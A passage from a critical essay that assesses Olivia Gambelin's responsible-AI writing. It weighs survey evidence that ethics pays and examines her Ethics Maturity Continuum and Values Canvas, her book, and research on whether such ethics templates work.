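Even a much better calculation would hold only if the ethics work caused the lower failure rate. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, used a clustering algorithm to sort companies by the scale and scope of the responsible AI programmes they reported. They called the most mature group, about 16% of respondents, "leaders". Stackpole reports that 41% of leaders had seen some measurable business benefit from responsible AI, compared with 14% of companies less invested in it. But companies were not randomly assigned to these groups, and the leaders may have been better run to begin with.

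The 2020 survey has an even more striking result, which Gambelin's article does not mention. Among companies with AI returns above 5%, 89% had largely or fully put in place standards and training on AI ethics. Among those with negative or no returns, the figure was 9%. This looks like excellent news for an ethics consultant until one sees what else the successful companies did:

- 87% had made similar progress on measuring the results of their AI, compared with 4% of the unsuccessful companies.
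- 77% had done so on business cases and plans, compared with 12%.
- They spent about twice as much of their revenue on AI and had on average 894 staff working on it, compared with 193.

A company with money and competent managers will probably do all these things, including the ethics training. Success may also come before the ethics programme, since a company whose AI makes money can more easily afford one.

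The count of failures also has problems. Nearly a quarter of respondents to the 2022 survey reported an AI failure, but *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article from the same research programme, puts the figure at 70% of respondents to its global survey. The figure seems to depend heavily on what people count as a failure. Mills and colleagues note that companies without responsible AI may not know they have had a failure. This would make responsible AI programmes look less effective than they are, so not all the errors favour Gambelin's argument.

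Gambelin's evidence that ethics pays is largely anecdotal. She told Pondering AI about a company that was ready to buy some software but chose another supplier after the vendor refused to share its responsible AI policy. She had only heard the story, but it shows one way ethics could bring in money, since a vendor without a policy loses sales if customers ask for one. It would be more convincing if a company introduced ethics reviews to some product teams before others, in random order, and compared their costs, incidents and earnings.

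### Pride, and conflicts with profit

After these figures, Gambelin writes that there is really only one reason to invest in responsible AI, which is that the work gives people such a deep understanding of what they are building that they cannot help building something they can be proud of. She calls the other reasons "just bonus benefits". She says clients in every project tell her they understand their AI more deeply than they had thought possible, and some have told her they fell in love with the technology again.

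This reason has the advantage of holding even if the return is zero. Gambelin told William Blair that people in Silicon Valley are tired of building things they don't believe in, so it may also matter more to staff than a percentage would. But she goes too far when she writes that ethics is the only way to build something to be proud of "without fail". People can understand a harmful product very well and still be proud of its engineering. The builders' pride also does little for a customer whom the bank's app has wrongly refused a loan. A better test would be whether the team would still be proud after explaining the app to that customer.

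When ethics and profit conflict, Gambelin usually advises looking further ahead. She wants an ethicist in the room who judges success by long-term impact, because others are already watching short-term revenue. She told Pondering AI that people light up when they realise they don't have to give up their values to succeed. This advice is little help when a harm stays profitable, and the same is true of her "hard no" in the boardroom. In MIT Sloan Management Review's panel of 20 experts, 17 agreed that mature programmes minimise AI failures. One of them, Richard Benjamins of Telefónica, warned that even a mature programme doesn't guarantee action, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model".

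Gambelin herself described such a case to William Blair. She said that Instagram had spent at least five years testing ways to hide the number of likes on a photo, and that engagement fell whenever it hid them. She concluded that Facebook should have studied the Like button's effects before people became so used to it. She also linked the button to a doubling or tripling of suicide rates within a year, but she gave no source and the claim is best ignored. Earlier research might have made the change cheaper, but Instagram would still have had to decide what to do once it knew that the kinder design reduced engagement.

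The bank could face the same choice. Its app could warn customers shortly before they go overdrawn, which would give them more control over their money but cost the bank some of its fees. Grateful customers might stay longer, but not necessarily long enough to make up the loss. In her essay in *The Equation*, Gambelin treats well-being as a limit on business risk, which implies that the bank should add the warning anyway if the fees endanger customers' well-being. In her later interviews, where ethics and success go together, she doesn't say how much income the bank should be prepared to lose.

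## How does her online writing relate to the Values Canvas and her book?

Gambelin has put much of her advice into two tools that a company can use without hiring her. The Ethics Maturity Continuum is for AI startups, and the Values Canvas, from her 2024 book, is for companies of any size.

### Grading a startup

Gambelin wrote the *Ethics Maturity Continuum* with Alayna Kennedy, also of Ethical Intelligence, and three people from the venture capital firm Benhamou Global Ventures (BGV): Anik Bose, Venkat Raghavan and Emmanuel Benhamou. It came out in April 2022 at the launch of the Ethical AI Governance Group (EAIGG), a community of AI practitioners, entrepreneurs and investors. EAIGG (2022) presented it as both a guide for founders and a way for investors to examine a startup's risks. Founders have less reason to be honest in a self-assessment that an investor will read than in a private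 one.

The Continuum has five criteria:

- Accountability means that somebody at the company answers for the effects of its AI and is responsible for governing it.
- Intentional design means thinking through what the product might do, including things nobody intended.
- Fairness means avoiding decisions based on traits that shouldn't matter, such as an applicant's gender.
- Social impact covers short- and long-term effects, especially on the well-being of the product's users.
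- Trust and transparency means that users understand how the company handles and protects their data.

A company rates below average, average or exemplary on each criterion, and each grade comes with a next step. The standards are lower for early-stage startups (seed to Series B funding) than for late-stage ones (Series C onwards).

Suppose the company with the tool for ranking job applicants is an early-stage startup whose founders handle AI governance themselves. It has a clear privacy strategy and a help desk for the employers who use the tool. But nobody has reviewed the tool's unintended consequences, checked the training data for bias or written down the company's values.

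| Criterion | Grade | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Average | Hire someone to build the company's AI governance protocols |
| Intentional design | Below | Finish a review of unintended consequences within 60 days |
| Fairness | Below | Document potential bias and assess all datasets and models for it within 90 days |
| Social impact | Below | Write a mission statement and values within 30 days and publish them |
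| Trust and transparency | Average | Put product management or the head of information security in charge of the privacy document, and set up a clear channel for user feedback |

This is a usable to-do list, and it makes sense to settle the company's values before reviewing the product. But bias, the problem most likely to hurt someone, has the longest deadline, and the Continuum doesn't require the startup to stop ranking people in the meantime. If the tool ranks 500 applicants a day, it will rank 45,000 over the 90 days.

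The Continuum also does little to protect people who are affected by a product but don't use or buy it. Its grades for social impact concern the well-being of end-users, and its grades for intentional design concern risks to customers. The startup's users and customers are employers, so only the fairness criterion clearly protects a rejected applicant. The startup could earn excellent grades on the other four criteria even if its product made job hunting miserable.

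A company's accountability grade can fall when it raises money. An early-stage startup is exemplary if it has a separate head of product management whose job includes AI governance. After Series C, the same arrangement is below average unless the company also has outside auditors or advisers. The stricter standard is defensible, since a larger company can usually harm more people and afford more checks. But an average grade at that stage requires an AI ethics adviser on the board of directors, and an exemplary one requires an executive responsible for AI, supported by an external ethics adviser or ethics board. The advice may still be right, but it is less convincing because Ethical Intelligence was selling ethics boards in 2022.

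Gambelin and her co-authors also tell founders that ethics leads to happier customers, better staff retention and "more favorable exits", meaning better outcomes when investors sell their shares. They give no figures to support these claims.

### Filling in the Values Canvas

Entrepreneurs often plan a new company on the Business Model Canvas, a template with nine areas to consider. Gambelin told Pondering AI that she borrowed the idea for the Values Canvas because she kept hearing people complain that they didn't know where to start with responsible AI or what they were missing.

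Her canvas also has nine elements, three in each of three pillars. On her *Values Canvas* page, she explains that People covers who builds or uses the AI, Process how they do it, and Technology what they build or use. Each element stands for a need that a company's responsible AI work has to meet.

The People elements are educate, motivate and communicate. Staff need training in what the company's values mean for their work. They also need a reason to apply that training, so Gambelin wants performance targets to reflect the values. Finally, they need to talk to each other. She has met many teams whose members all say they practise responsible AI but give different answers when she asks how. Sometimes one of them has spent six months looking for a solution that a colleague has had for a year. The downloadable template on her page lists the other six elements, under Process and Technology.

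A company fills in the canvas by noting what it already does for each element. The gaps show where to spend the next quarter's budget. One activity can cover several elements. Gambelin's example is a quarterly workshop that would cover the whole People pillar by training staff in fairness, rewarding anyone who finds a new way to reduce bias, and spending half its time on what people have been working on.

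She says smaller companies tend to rely on education, while larger ones prefer formal frameworks they can run on governance software. She warns against imposing a rigid framework on a company whose teams are used to making their own decisions, because those teams won't adopt it. Sometimes adding a step to a tool people already use is enough.

The founders of the ranking startup might start with People and find that their engineers have had no training on bias. Salespeople earn a bonus for each new employer they sign up, but nobody earns anything for delaying a bad release. One engineer noticed months ago that the tool marks down people with career breaks, but had no meeting at which to mention it. Under Process, the founders realise that they release each new version as soon as it works. Under Technology, they find that the ranking model learned from the past hiring decisions of three customers.

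The Continuum would probably not have revealed the bonuses or the silent engineer, because none of its grades depends on staff training, incentives or conversation. The closest it comes is a set of governance objectives for the head of product management, a role this startup hasn't filled. The canvas, as Gambelin describes it, has no grades or deadlines, so the founders could write "lunchtime talk" under "educate" and consider it done. A startup this small could easily use both tools, the canvas to find out why nobody had checked for bias and the Continuum to set a date for checking.

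Gambelin returned to the canvas in two newsletter posts in 2024. "Seeking Domain Feedback for AI Alignment", from 28 August, is a case study, and "How to Use a Hammer in the World of AI", from 4 September, is about making the canvas's use cases concrete. Examples chosen by a tool's designer help people use it, but they can't show how well it works.

### The book

*Responsible AI* is a guide for business leaders, with case studies from companies such as IKEA, Nvidia, Rolls-Royce and NatWest, according to its publisher, Kogan Page. It has 14 chapters, grouped into three parts in Perlego's e-book listing.

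The five chapters of part one explain how a company can find and define its values, use ethics both to manage risk and to innovate, and fit responsible AI to its objectives. They end with the case for and against investing. Part two begins with a "blindspot" in responsible AI and a tool to fix it, presumably the canvas, then gives each pillar a chapter. Part three covers the phases of adoption, how to build a strategy, who should be responsible for it and what jobs exist in the field. This order implies that a company should decide what it values before it designs a programme, and design the programme before it decides who runs it.

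Ayşegül Güzel, an AI auditor, has adapted the book's method for choosing values in Hive Mind's guide for civil society organisations, *The Responsible AI Roadmap for CSOs* (last updated in July 2026). An organisation collects 12 to 20 candidate principles and asks of each whether regulation requires or encourages it, whether funders, partners and the community expect it, and whether the organisation already holds it. Three yeses make a principle primary, two make it secondary and one makes it tertiary. Güzel recommends three to seven primary principles, each defined in enough detail to test a project against it. Her example is Khan Academy, the online education provider, whose principle about educational goals requires a clear goal, a plan to measure the AI's impact and safeguards against other uses.

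For the ranking startup, fairness would easily get three yeses. But suppose the founders also believe that rejected applicants deserve a useful explanation. The employers who buy the tool have little reason to ask for this, and if the law doesn't require it either, the principle would be only tertiary. The method therefore favours values that already have powerful supporters. It also ranks principles partly by whether the law requires them, although Gambelin thinks ethics begins where regulation ends. Güzel softens this by saying that a tertiary principle may still be important and advising organisations to include the people they serve in the discussion if they can.

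The book has won several prizes, including bronze medals from the Axiom Business Book Awards and the Foreword Indies. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Geoff Schaefer, head of responsible AI at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, called the canvas one of the few frameworks he had seen that make responsible AI more practical "rather than more abstract". No independent press or scholarly review seems to have appeared.

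The closest substitute is NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, a page of short, unsigned comments by readers. One found the book very approachable for a layperson. Another, with more than twenty years in digital work, thought it good for beginners but perhaps not for someone that experienced. A third had expected a book for practitioners and decided it was for executives. Three comments are limited evidence, but they fit the publisher's description of the audience.

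### Which ideas came first?

Only a few of the links between Gambelin's writing and her tools are documented. Gambelin says on *Responsible AI*, her web page for the book, that the canvas originated in the book. She is also the source for the claim that it draws on the Business Model Canvas.

Some of Gambelin's online writing came from the book. Her Built In article, for example, was drawn from it, probably from chapter five, which gives five reasons not to invest and one reason to do so. The article keeps one of each. Her newsletter shares its name, *In Pursuit of Good Tech*, with the last chapter, though she may have come up with the phrase before she started either.

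The other connections are inferred, and the best supported is the pairing of risk and innovation. Gambelin paired them in her 2021 essay in *The Equation*, and again shortly before the book was published, when she told William Blair what her clients ask about. In the book, the pairing has its own chapter, "The Duality of Ethics". The French bookseller Lavoisier still lists what appears to be an earlier outline, with one chapter on ethics as a way to mitigate risk and another on the power of ethics by design, which suggests that this chapter was once two.

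The same outline already has the three pillars, but introduces them in a chapter called "How to start your Responsible AI journey". In the finished book, the chapter about the blindspot and the tool is in that position. Gambelin may therefore have settled on the pillars first and designed the canvas while writing the book, for people who didn't know where to start.

The pillars may be older still. The Continuum, published two years before the book, mentions all three in its closing remarks, which say that ethical AI requires technical capability "as well as the people and processes" to make a company responsible. But people, process and technology are often grouped together in management writing, so this isn't strong evidence that the Continuum led to the canvas. The Continuum is more likely to have led to the book's chapter on the phases of adoption, because both are meant to show a company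 where it stands.

"Brave" also has a successor in the book, the chapter on roles and responsibilities, whose title refers to "the responsible AI professional" rather than the AI ethicist. According to Kogan Page, the book still discusses the ethicist's role, but the new title suits a job market in which few companies advertise for ethicists.

### Do templates like these work?

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the Continuum or the Values Canvas. The most useful evidence is about a different tool, the Data Ethics Canvas, published in 2017 by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit. The Data Ethics Canvas is a single page of questions about a project's data sources, the people it affects, its impact and ways to reduce harm. People downloaded it 3,525 times in 2024.

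For *Brokering Ethics*, a 2025 study from King's College London, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 people who had used the canvas since June 2021. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The researchers asked interviewees how they had used the canvas and what they thought it had achieved, but avoided the details of particular projects, which organisations are often reluctant to share. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

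The canvas worked well for getting people to take part. One interviewee said a playbook would have been off-putting because it means a lot of reading, whereas the canvas is a single page. Another liked being able to show it to colleagues who asked why the team was raising ethical questions, as proof that "We're not just making this stuff up". It helped everyone interviewed notice at least some ethical issues in their projects. Most used it in workshops, where several found one to three hours too short to work out what to do next.

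The workshops' later effects are much less clear. People who ran them often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, and formal evaluation was lacking. But two interviewees said the canvas had helped to stop a project that was too risky, and others said it had allowed a project to go ahead once the team saw how to deal with its concerns. Two interviewees had developed their own versions with compulsory follow-up.

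Success depended heavily on a champion inside the organisation or a skilled facilitator, and on whether someone with authority took part. Worth and colleagues cite "Brave" on the burden this puts on individuals.

These results probably make the tool look better than it is. Most of the interviewees were its champions, seven of them worked at the ODI, and all relied on memory. Two of the three researchers also worked part-time at the ODI, though not on the canvas. Worth and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory and caution against applying them directly to other tools.

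Some of it still seems likely to apply to Gambelin's canvas. Hers is also a simple template with a few broad headings, so it should be good at starting conversations and may be as weak on follow-up as the ODI's. It has the advantage of covering the whole organisation and not just a project. Its "motivate" and "communicate" boxes are about the kind of organisational obstacle that the ODI's users ran into, but writing "bonuses reward only sales" in a box doesn't give anyone the authority to change them. The Continuum deals with follow-up more directly by setting deadlines, although a startup that misses one faces no penalty unless an investor cares.

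Another study supports teaching values through examples, as Gambelin often does. For *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits*, Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops in which 17 early-career AI researchers used toolkits from Nokia and MIT. Examples and open-ended questions helped participants understand values and think about how to build them into AI systems. Each workshop lasted two and a half hours, and the study didn't follow any product to launch.

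At one stage of choosing their toolkits, Sadek and colleagues checked 21 candidates for signs of recent use, such as search rankings and mentions in practitioners' lists, and only six passed. Many responsible AI toolkits may therefore fail because nobody uses them. Güzel's guide shows that someone has used at least one method from Gambelin's book, though it doesn't show whether the method works.

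The Continuum would be fairly easy to test because its deadlines are specific. EAIGG could ask startups 90 days after their assessment whether they had published their values, reviewed unintended consequences and checked their data for bias. It could compare them with similar startups that were still waiting to take the assessment. For the ranking tool, it would also need to compare the rankings before and after, since a startup can document a bias without removing it.
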